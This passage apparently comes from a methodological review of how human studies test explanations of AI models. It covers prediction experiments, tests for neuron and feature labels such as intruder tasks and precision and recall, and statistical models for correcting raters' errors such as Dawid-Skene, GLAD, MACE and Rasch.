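They also asked people how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility correlated only .012 with precision, although people's ratings correlated .39 with one another. This is better evidence than the 2020 ratings. Even if 70% of the variation in each measure were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to .04.

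Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. With so few people, this small gain could easily be chance. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

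Some explanations seem to have made predictions worse. One participant read that mail carriers had been compared with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead people to abandon a correct first guess. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar effect when AI models make the predictions. Specific, confident explanations misled the stronger models.

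The room for improvement also differs between studies. People who already predict 82% of outputs can gain at most 18 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (score with explanations − score without) / (100% − score without)

Their own predictors were AI models, but the formula works equally well for people:

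| Study and task | Without explanations | With explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal: census records, LIME | 70.7% | 82.0% | 38% |
| Colin and colleagues: wolves, Grad-CAM | 61.6% | 82.5% | 54% |
| Colin and colleagues: foxes, Grad-CAM | 59.9% | 53.7% | −16% |
| Arora and colleagues: hotel reviews, LIME | 57.1% | 56.4% | −2% |
| Hong and Roth: yes/no questions, GPT-4 | 61.4% | 63.4% | 5% |

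The two large gains were the best results among several methods, so they probably overstate slightly how much those methods help. Both came from tasks in which knowing a few simple facts helped people a lot in predicting the model.

### Open-ended answers

A model can word a summary of a news article in many ways, so people can't be expected to predict the exact text. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into small claims, such as that the summary should include the key event. Student annotators checked whether each element named in the claims appeared in a new article and in the model's summary of it. For medical advice, they checked whether the patient's details and the suggested steps reappeared.

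The new summaries of news contained 81% to 89% of the expected elements, while the new medical advice contained 51% to 59%. The researchers suggest that models explain skills better than decisions that depend on knowledge, because a small change in symptoms can justify quite different advice.

The score for news may be high because the explanations said little specific about what the model would do. The researchers had told the model to describe its approach in general terms, and almost any news summary includes the key event. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much the explanations helped people predict the model. The medical figures are less reliable for another reason, which is that the language model that split the explanations into claims did so correctly only 57% of the time.

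Chen and colleagues proposed turning open-ended prediction back into a forced choice, where people read the explanation and pick the model's real output from among fakes. For example, if the explanation is that the model favours named people and places, the fakes should leave them out. People could also try the task without the explanation to supply the missing baseline.

### Explanations that leak the answer

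An explanation can help people predict an output just by restating it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what marathon runners risk if they push themselves too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone can pick the model's answer from that sentence without learning how the model chose it.

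Explanations written by people also leak the answer. The researchers estimate that about 85% leak in one collection of commonsense questions, and about 97% in a collection about whether one sentence follows from another. Removing them all would leave very little to study, so the researchers instead sort explanations by whether the answer can be predicted from the explanation alone. In each group, they measure how much adding the explanation improves predictions made from the input alone, then average the two gains with equal weight.

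Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise people's scores by 20 points, while the other ten mislead people and lower their scores by 10. The average gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 points. The adjusted gain weights the two groups equally, so it is (20 − 10)/2 = 5 points. This makes the harm from the misleading explanations easier to see, but half of the result depends on only ten cases, so the study needs a large sample.

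Hase and colleagues also collected 902 crowd ratings of explanation quality. These ratings were more closely related to whether an explanation leaked the answer than to whether it helped anyone predict the model's output from the input and explanation together. Raters seem to have scored explanations higher for restating the answer.

Preventing leakage is simpler than correcting for it when researchers can choose the study design. They can hide explanations during the test, as Colin and colleagues did, or ask about a different input from the one explained.

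### Memory load

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which they couldn't look at again while predicting. So a poor result might reflect a person's memory more than the explanation. The prototype method helped only in the counterfactual test, where people had the explanation in front of them.

Arora and colleagues shortened the delay by testing people after every two training examples, and Colin and colleagues let people look back at examples during the test. Both are sensible precautions, but memory probably isn't the main reason for the poor results. People's predictions of the hotel review classifiers didn't improve even with the shorter delay, and heatmaps of foxes didn't help people who could look back.

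### Unnatural changes

Counterfactual tests need changed inputs, and automatic changes can produce nonsense. In the 2020 experiment, a film "rich with human events" became one "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defend such inputs because the model will still respond to them, and they wanted to cover all of its behaviour. That is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to cover every possible input, but an accurate explanation of how a model handles ordinary reviews may not help people predict its response to gibberish.

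For tabular data, Mayne and colleagues looked for real records that differed from the original in no more than two features, such as two patients of different ages. For free text, researchers could have people write the changes, or at least check them.

The type of change made in the follow-up question also affects the result. In Hong and Roth's study, people without an explanation correctly predicted 82% of answers when the follow-up only replaced a word such as "all" with "some", but 36%, worse than a coin toss, when it reversed an assumption behind the question. A researcher could make the same explanations look useful or useless by choosing different follow-ups, so it is best to choose the types of change before seeing any results.

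If a change is too large, people can understand the explanation perfectly and still mispredict the model's answer. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights. People must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. They may get this wrong because they don't know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

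### Accurate but too complex

People can't predict much from an accurate explanation that is too complex to follow, so prediction tests measure accuracy and ease of use together. Colin and colleagues consider this a strength, but it is a serious limitation for a researcher who wants to measure accuracy alone.

The hotel review experiment shows that accurate explanations may barely help people predict a model. One of its classifiers added up a weight for each word, and the explanations displayed those weights, so they were accurate by construction. Yet people correctly predicted only 54.5% of its outputs with the explanations, compared with 53.1% without them. If the researchers had known nothing about the classifier, they might have concluded that the explanations were false.

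If a study simplifies an explanation, people may fail with the simplified version even though they could use the original, or succeed even though they couldn't. One of the models in HIVE was a tree with 511 decision points, and Kim and colleagues had people work through only the last two steps. According to *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), HIVE also hid some of the scores that such models use and grouped their examples in a way the models don't.

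Good predictions don't prove that an explanation describes the model's internal steps either. The list of telltale words that helped people manipulate the BERT classifier came from a different, much simpler model that agreed with it on 88% of reviews. The list showed what would change BERT's output but not how BERT computed it. Counterfactual tests are therefore best suited to explanations meant to show what would change an answer.

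If people fail to predict a model from its explanations, the failure is easier to interpret when the study also includes a second model whose workings are known, explained in the same format. If people can't predict the second model either, the format or the task is probably too hard. If they can, their failure with the first is better evidence against its explanations.

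## How can people test an explanation of a single neuron or feature?

Researchers can ask people which inputs activate a unit, such as a neuron or a learned feature, and check their answers against the recorded activations. Some studies show people examples of inputs that activate the unit, to see whether it follows a pattern people can recognise. Others give people a written label, which may not describe that pattern.

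### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Intruder tests are older than most work on neurons. A topic model gives each topic it finds in a document collection a probability for every word, but no name. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether these topics meant anything to people. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder that had a low probability in that topic, and asked people to find it. They chose intruders with a high probability in another topic so that people couldn't spot them just because they were rare.

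Crowd workers saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. Most people quickly find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and will be right about one time in six.

One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. Someone rating the same list might have decided it was about politics and scored it well. Such ratings, usually on a three-point scale, are the main alternative to the intruder test that *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes.

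Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model. People found it hardest to spot the intruder in topics from the kind that usually predicted new documents best. One possible reason is that this model finds closely related topics, so an intruder from a neighbouring topic might almost fit. The score therefore depends on the intruder as well as the topic.

The result also depends on what people know. Early trials required too much encyclopaedic knowledge, so the researchers removed proper nouns. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) notes that researchers still use word intrusion often, but rarely on specialised texts, partly because human judgments are expensive. A lay rater might miss the intruder in a coherent medical topic.

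### Choosing between two images

For units in image classifiers, researchers use a similar task. One side of the screen shows nine images that activate the unit strongly, and the other shows nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new images, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The person picks the one they think activates the unit strongly and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing scores 50% on average, and because this is a forced choice, a tendency to say yes can't raise the score.

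Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used the task to evaluate synthetic images. A computer makes each one by starting with random noise and changing the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation. Many researchers thought these images showed what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs could. The team included photographs only as a baseline.

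Ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as reference images, 82% with synthetic images, and close to half the time with no reference images. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people again did better with photographs, and there was no significant difference between lay people and people who knew this kind of network. The task was much harder when people saw only one strongly activating image instead of nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. They then chose correctly 73% of the time with photographs and about 65% with synthetic images.

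Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the two test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but people can choose correctly without understanding what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, for example, the photographs that activate it most will probably show birds. Someone who wrongly thinks it responds to beaks will still choose a bird over a car, and could get every item right.

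### Covering part of the image

Researchers can change the image to separate the effect of feathers from that of beaks. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, they covered the square that reduced the activation most when hidden, and in the other, the square that reduced it least. People then had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to feathers should pick the copy in which the feathers are visible.

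The team recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 50 in each group. People chose correctly 68% of the time with synthetic reference images, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs or other kinds of reference image. People who saw no references scored 60%, so the references added only 6 to 8 points. Without that control group, the scores could only have been compared with guessing, and the references would have seemed to help more than twice as much.

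People can do fairly well without references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Simply choosing the copy that shows more of the main object scored 63%, without any information about the unit. Careless crowd workers don't explain the small gain from references, since the two lead authors took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

The squares were all the same size, so one square could easily cover both the feathers and the beak. Smaller or better-fitting patches would test people's understanding more precisely. People tended to do better when the two copies' activations differed more.

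### Easy items overstate understanding

The largest study of this kind, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), used the original two-image task to test whether newer and larger models had units that were easier to understand. It covered 767 units from nine vision models, the largest with 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Some models were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

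More than 1,900 crowd workers gave 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The researchers excluded people who missed more than one of five obvious catch trials, rushed through the task, or nearly always chose the image in the same position. They also discarded 10,570 responses only because the worker had already taken part.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time with photographs, whichever model the unit came from. They did slightly worse on units from the newest models than on units from GoogLeNet, the oldest. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both.

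A score of 80% suggests that people understand most units reasonably well, but the strongly activating test images ranked just below the reference images, in the top 200 or so of about a million. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on two of the models with the same kind of references but less extreme test images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations.

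Performance fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at lower percentiles. With synthetic references, which the team tested only at the 99th percentile, people did little better than chance. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images in the collection, but about 10,000 others activate it more. People had learned to recognise the most extreme images, which helped them little with the rest of even the top few percent.

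People didn't necessarily understand the units they had understood best on the easy items when they were tested on harder ones. So researchers can't use an easy test to identify well-understood units and then assume that the explanations of those units cover more ordinary inputs.

The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its extremes and to something else at lower activations, because the reference images wouldn't show people what to look for. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distributions of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This doesn't rule out the problem, because a unit that responds strongly to dogs and a little less to cats could also produce a smooth curve. But even if a unit does respond to different things at different strengths, the test result still counts against explaining it by its extreme images,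 since these leave out part of what it does.

A study should therefore include test inputs from several levels of activation and report a score for each level. The easiest items can still show whether people have understood the task.

### Features of language models

A single neuron in a language model often activates on unrelated things, so many researchers study learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's activations, represents each activation pattern as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will have one recognisable meaning.

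Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the word intrusion task to such features. The rater sees five short excerpts of text. Four activate the feature, and the rater has to find the fifth, which activates a different feature instead. Nobody has to write a label first, so a poor label can't make a clear feature look obscure.

In each item, the four activating excerpts came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the items together covered the whole range. On 105 features of a small language model, human raters found the intruder 64% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Their accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

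The scores from this task and from the image tasks look more different than they are, because it is harder to guess one of five than one of two. Normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, puts them on the same scale:

| Task | Score without an explanation | Score with examples | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two extreme images, photographs, one model | about 50% | 92% | 84% |
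| Two extreme images, synthetic references, one model | about 50% | 82% | 64% |
| Two extreme images, photographs, nine models | 50% (guessing) | about 80% | 60% |
| Two partly covered images, synthetic references | 60% | 68% | 20% |
| Five texts, all levels of activation | 20% (guessing) | 64% | 55% |
| Five texts, strongest activations | 20% (guessing) | 78% | 73% |

The models and items differ too much to rank the methods. But the gains are larger for extreme inputs than for the full range of inputs, and smallest when people had to know which part of an input mattered.

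The human raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They tried to limit what they could learn during the task by mixing the features and hiding the level of activation. But they knew how the task worked and what such features tend to look like, so other people might well score lower. Borowski and colleagues found that experts did no better, but recognising a pattern in photographs may need less background knowledge than recognising one in computer code or a foreign language.

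The highlighting may also give away the intruder. The activating excerpts had the words that activated the feature highlighted, while the intruder had random words highlighted. A rater could sometimes spot the intruder by its haphazard highlights, without working out what the other excerpts had in common. Highlighting the words that activate the intruder's own feature would remove this clue.

The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task and ranked the features in much the same order as the human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Paulo and Belrose also used another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to test whether strong and weak activations have the same content. This time all five excerpts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four came from the top tenth of activations and one from the bottom, the model found the odd one out 51% of the time, so the weak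 excerpt often differed noticeably from the others. Showing people only the strongest examples would therefore give them an incomplete picture of many features.

Some newer tests still rely on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) replaces human raters with models of how similar two images look to people, and has these models find the odd one out. The test measures how consistent the unit's strongest inputs are, so a good score would again describe only those inputs.

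### Does the label fit?

A unit that people recognise easily can still have a wrong label. The usual way to test a label is to show people the inputs that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits them. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier crowd studies typically did this. People can answer the question without seeing inside the model, but their answers give a researcher only half of the information needed, because they cover only the inputs that activate the unit most.

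Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a label as a prediction about which inputs activate the unit. Such a prediction can fail by leaving out inputs that do activate the unit, or by including inputs that don't. Two measures capture these errors:

recall = activating inputs that fit the label / all activating inputs

precision = activating inputs that fit the label / all inputs that fit the label

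Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs contains 300 animals, including 100 dogs. Twenty of the dogs are poodles, and five of the poodles are white. A unit activates only on the poodles. The last column of the table shows the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only if both precision and recall are high.

| Label | Photographs that fit | Recall | Precision | F1 |
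|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 20 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Dog | 100 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Animal | 300 | 100% | 7% | 0.13 |
| White poodle | 5 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |

If a unit activates for the 20 poodles in a set of 100 dog photographs but not for the other 80 dogs, "dog" is too broad a label. Raters who see only the photographs that activate the unit will still correctly agree that "dog" fits every one, so the label gets a perfect score. "Animal" does too. Adding raters wouldn't help, because their answers are already correct. The question measures recall, the share of activating photographs that the label fits, and a vague enough label always has perfect recall.

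This favours labelling methods that produce broad labels. A researcher comparing two methods this way could easily prefer one that produces "animal" to one that produces "white poodle", even though "white poodle" is closer to what the unit does.

Some researchers generate new inputs that fit the label and check whether the unit activates. This measures precision, which favours labels that are too narrow. For example, "white poodle" would get a perfect score for a unit that activates on all dogs.

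Counting all correct predictions doesn't solve the problem either. Predictions based on the label "dog" are right for 92% of the 1,000 photographs, because most contain no dog and don't activate the unit. Predictions based on a label that fitted none of the photographs would be right for 98%.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 ways of scoring labels penalize those that are too narrow or too broad. They started with a record of which inputs fit the correct label. In one test, they deleted half of the matches at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they added random matches until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five scores passed both tests, including F1 and the correlation between a unit's activation and whether the label fits. Recall never fell when they added matches. The researchers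 describe passing as a minimum requirement, so it doesn't prove that a score is good.

They count the two-image choice among the scores that fail to detect overly broad labels when a unit rarely activates. For the poodle unit, suppose people know only the label "dog" and have to choose between a poodle and a random photograph that doesn't activate the unit. The random photograph shows another dog only 8% of the time, and people then have to guess, so they will be right 96% of the time, compared with 100% with the label "poodle". A small study could miss that difference. If the second photograph always shows another breed of dog, people with the label "dog" will be right only 50% of the time, which makes it obvious that the label is too broad.

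The same applies to intruder tests. An intruder about walking a dog stands out among excerpts about kilograms and tons, even to someone who wrongly thinks the feature covers all units of measurement. An excerpt about hours or miles would test that idea much better.

### How labels fail in practice

The most detailed evidence on real labels comes from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which examined 300 of the labels that GPT-4 had scored highest for neurons in GPT-2 XL. To measure precision, the researchers had a language model write sentences containing words that fitted the label, and recorded whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they looked for text that activated the neuron and had the language model decide whether that text fitted the label.

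Besides the precision of 0.64, the researchers found a recall of 0.50 and an average F1 of 0.56. The recall means that about half of the text that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. They counted any activation above zero. A higher threshold might improve recall by excluding weak activations, but it could only lower precision, because fewer of the inputs that fit the label would count as activating the neuron.

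Many of the precision errors would be hard to guess from the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated for Wednesday but not in a sentence about Thursday. A neuron supposedly for the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists did not activate for Stephen Hawking, and one for colour words did not activate for magenta. A person who saw only sentences that activate these neurons would have no reason to suspect these errors.

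GPT-4's scores missed these errors because of how Bills et al. chose the texts. Each score came from ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in one text in a thousand, the five random texts will include it only about 0.5% of the time. In nearly all other cases, the label can get a perfect score even though its precision is 50%.

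Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested this way of sampling. Correlation passed both of their tests on inputs drawn evenly from the whole collection, but failed to detect broad labels when half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most. Random texts are a weak control because they rarely include the near misses that would expose a bad label.

Even a label with perfect recall and precision describes only what activates a unit. It doesn't show that the model uses the unit for anything related to the label. The GPT-2 XL researchers also tested for such use, with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activation of a neuron labelled for years with its activation on another prompt, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels suggested. A study of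 labels should state whether they are meant to describe a unit's inputs or its effect on the output, because the other tests in this section cover only the inputs.

### Building items for a label

People can help measure both recall and precision without judging the label as an explanation or guessing how the model works. They see one input at a time and decide whether it fits the label, for example whether a photograph shows a dog. The researcher then compares their answers with the recorded activations.

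To measure recall, the researcher samples inputs that activate the unit, at all levels of activation, whether or not they seem to fit the label. To measure precision, the researcher samples inputs that fit the label, whether or not they activate the unit. Suppose a unit labeled "dog" activates only on poodles, and 20% of the dogs in the dataset are poodles. If the researcher picked ten poodles and ten other dogs for balance, the label would appear to have a precision of 50% instead of 20%. Deliberate near misses are better kept in a separate set with its own score.

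People should test a label on inputs that were not used to produce it. If an AI model wrote "dog" after seeing the 20 photographs that activate a unit most strongly, the label will naturally fit those 20.

Labels can also be ambiguous. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. If raters disagree about such cases, how well the label seems to fit the unit will depend on who reads it. The researcher can specify the meaning in the instructions before anyone sees the activations, or can let raters mark inputs as unclear and then report how often they did so.

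## How can a study correct for raters' mistakes?

People who check hundreds of photographs against a label such as "dog" make mistakes. The usual remedy is to show each photograph to several raters and take the majority vote. Majority voting works badly when the labeled concept is rare, and most concepts are rare in a large collection.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 photographs show a dog, three people judge each photograph, and each answer has a 23% chance of being wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues measured roughly this error rate among crowd workers doing a similar task (*Beyond Top Activations*, 2026).

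If a photograph shows a dog, the probability that exactly two of the three people say yes is 3 × 0.77² × 0.23, or 41%. The 3 is there because any one of them could be the person who is wrong. If there is no dog, the probability is 3 × 0.23² × 0.77, or 12%. Two yes votes are therefore more than three times as likely when there is a dog. But 19 times as many photographs have no dog, so most of the photographs with two yes votes have none:

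| Yes votes out of three | Photographs with a dog | Photographs without a dog | Probability of a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 12 | 66% |
| 2 | 20 | 116 | 15% |
| 1 | 6 | 389 | 2% |
| 0 | 1 | 434 | 0.1% |

Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for any number of raters:

odds of a dog = odds before the votes × (0.77/0.23)^(yes votes − no votes)

The odds before the votes are 50 to 950, or 1/19. Two yes votes and one no vote multiply them by 3.35, giving odds of 0.176, or a probability of 0.176/1.176 = 15%. Three yes votes multiply them by 3.35³, giving odds of 1.98, or a probability of 66%.

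The majority is right about 87% of the photographs, but saying "no dog" every time would be right for 95%. Of the 171 photographs in which the majority sees a dog, 128 have none. Adding raters reduces these mistakes only slowly: with nine people per photograph, about 41% of the photographs with a majority of yes votes would still have no dog.

The results also depend heavily on the error rate. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13% in an earlier version of their study, which used clear concepts such as lizards. At that rate, three yes votes out of three mean a 94% chance that the concept is there. Researchers therefore need to measure the error rate on their own material, ideally for each rater.

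### Raters who make different mistakes

A noise model describes statistically how raters make mistakes, and researchers use it to infer the right answer from several ratings. The calculation above uses a simple noise model in which every rater has the same error rate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more flexible model for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient.

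Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true category. For yes/no questions, it comes down to a hit rate and a false alarm rate. The probability that an item belongs to category *k* is then

P(*k*, given the answers) ∝ π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, answer 1) × θ₂(*k*, answer 2) × …

π(*k*) is the share of all items in category *k*, and θ₁(*k*, answer 1) is the probability that the first rater gives answer 1 when the true category is *k*. The sign ∝ means the researcher calculates the right-hand side for every category and then scales the results to add up to 1.

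Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2:

| Rater | Answers "1" when the truth is 1 | Answers "1" when the truth is 2 | Answer to this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Second | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Third | 90% | 20% | 2 |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of category 1 is therefore only 11%, although two of the three raters chose it. This is partly because category 1 is less common, but if the categories were equally common, its probability would still be only 34%, and category 2, the third rater's choice, would remain more likely.

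The model can also use answers from biased raters. If a rater accepts 90% of true explanations and 70% of false ones, a yes multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by only about 1.3, while a no divides them by 3. If a rater says yes 90% of the time regardless of the truth, the answers have no effect on the result.

To estimate the confusion matrices, researchers need the right answers, which they don't have. Dawid and Skene's method therefore alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters' error rates. The researcher can start with the majority votes as provisional answers and compare each rater with them. If 50 photographs provisionally count as showing a dog and a rater said yes to 40 of them, that rater's hit rate is 80%. The researcher then puts these rates into the formula to get a new probability that each photograph shows a dog. When the rates are estimated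 again, a photograph with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a dog photograph. The researcher repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

The answers alone can't show whether most raters are right. If every label were reversed and every confusion matrix adjusted to match, the model would fit the answers equally well. Starting from the majority vote amounts to assuming that most raters do better than chance.

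The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true category is fixed, and that each rater's error rates are the same for all items in a category. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows how the second assumption can fail. If some raters know only one type of item and the rest know only another, the formula averages each person's strengths and weaknesses. In a study of language model features, the formula would give a programmer's answers the same weight for code as for medical texts.

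Detailed models also need a lot of data. A full confusion matrix for a seven-point scale has 42 free parameters per rater, too many to estimate from twenty answers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes simpler models that give each rater one accuracy per true category, or a single accuracy overall.

Passonneau and Carpenter tried the full model on crowd workers' judgments of which meaning a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 workers per sentence. The model gave most sentences a label with high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The labels cost less than half as much as those from the conventional method. Because the model estimates the certainty, the estimates are only as trustworthy as its assumptions.

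### Difficult items

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), take into account that some items are harder than others. Their model, GLAD, is for questions with two possible answers:

P(the rater is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

The number α is the rater's ability, and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with a β of 1, and 62% of the time when β is 0.25. A rater with an ability of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to give the wrong answer. GLAD assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another, given their ability and the item's difficulty. Researchers estimate α and β with a loop similar to Dawid and Skene's.

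Whitehill and colleagues simulated a mixture of good and bad raters judging easy and hard images. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid–Skene model and 11.2% for majority vote. In a real test, 20 crowd workers judged whether people in 160 photographs were smiling from enjoyment or just socially. GLAD's labels matched those of two experts on 125 photographs, and the majority vote matched on 115. The task was evidently hard, since labelling every smile as social would have matched the experts on 102.

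GLAD is closely related to item response theory, a family of models for scoring exams. Examiners know the right answers, and so do researchers who ask people to predict a model's output, so both can estimate ability and difficulty directly. In the simplest item response model, the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer is the person's ability minus the item's difficulty.

In GLAD, a competent rater's chance of being right falls towards 50% as an item gets harder, but never below it. This is a weakness when raters judge explanations, because a false explanation that reads well could fool most competent raters. If nearly all of them accept it, GLAD will label it true and easy to judge.

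### Raters who aren't trying

Some crowd workers answer at random or always pick the same option so that they can earn money faster. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed a model to detect them:

P(answer *a*, given true answer *t*) = θ × [1 if *a* = *t*, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(*a*)

Here θ is the probability that the rater is trying on any given item, and ξ(*a*) is how often the rater picks *a* when not trying. Suppose a rater is asked whether photographs contain a dog, tries on 60% of them, and says yes to the rest. The rater will say yes to every photograph with a dog and to 40% of those without one, so a yes is weak evidence of a dog, but a no is conclusive.

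MACE assumes that raters who try are always right, and that the answers of those who don't are unrelated to the truth. It also assumes that raters behave independently and that all categories are equally likely before any answers are considered. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that raters who try can still make mistakes, but they wanted a model simple enough to estimate without known answers.

They tested it on three language tasks. The estimates of workers' trustworthiness correlated .90 to .91 with the share of items those workers got right, while workers' average agreement with each other correlated .73 to .81 with that share. The labels improved less. Compared with majority vote, accuracy rose from 90% to 93% on one task and from 93% to 94% on another, and stayed at 99% on the third, where almost everyone was right. Leaving out the 10% of items with the least certain labels raised accuracy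 on the first task to as much as 96%.

MACE's assumption that raters who try are always right is risky in a study of explanations. If most honest raters accept a fluent but false explanation, MACE will tend to lower the trustworthiness estimates of the few who rejected it.

### Lenient and severe raters

On a rating scale, two people may rank explanations in the same order but differ in how generous they are. If each rater scores only some of the explanations, one explanation can come out ahead just because its raters were lenient. The many-facet Rasch model, which researchers use for essays and clinical exams, estimates each rater's severity and adjusts for it. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (2024) gives a simple form of the model:

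log(P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)) = *B* − *D* − *C* − *F*(*k*)

In a study of explanations, *B* would be the quality of the explanation, *D* would be how hard it is to score well on a criterion such as completeness, and *C* would be the severity of the rater. *F*(*k*) is how hard it is to get from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. Severity is measured in logits, and each extra logit divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. If one rater chooses a 5 over a 4 half the time, a rater who is one logit more severe will choose it 27% of the time.

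Such differences can be very large. *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate the Chief Resident Selection* examined how 55 raters scored candidates for a senior hospital post. The raters' severity ranged from −2.17 to 2.26 logits. If the most lenient rater chose the higher of two neighbouring scores for a candidate 90% of the time, the most severe rater would choose it about 10% of the time. Five raters gave every candidate the top score on every question they answered.

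The basic model assumes that a rater's severity never changes. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* notes that it probably fluctuates, and describes an extension that allows for this. The basic model also assumes that all raters space the steps on the scale in the same way. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* describes a version with separate steps for each rater, which would suit a study where some raters avoid 1s and 7s. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) developed a hierarchical model in which each answer has an unobserved true category, and raters differ in how severely and consistently they score it.

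No version of the model works unless raters score some of the same explanations. If two groups have no explanations in common, the researcher can't tell whether one group is more lenient or scored better explanations. Even with overlap, the model measures each rater's severity only relative to other raters. Adding one logit to the quality of every explanation and to the severity of every rater changes none of the model's predictions, so the model can't remove a shared tendency among raters to agree with the statements they are given.

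### Testing neuron labels on all inputs

Oikarinen and colleagues used a noise model to make a better test of neuron labels affordable. They scored each label by how well its concept's presence correlated with the neuron's activation across all inputs, not only those that activate the neuron most:

correlation = average over all inputs of (standardised activation × standardised presence)

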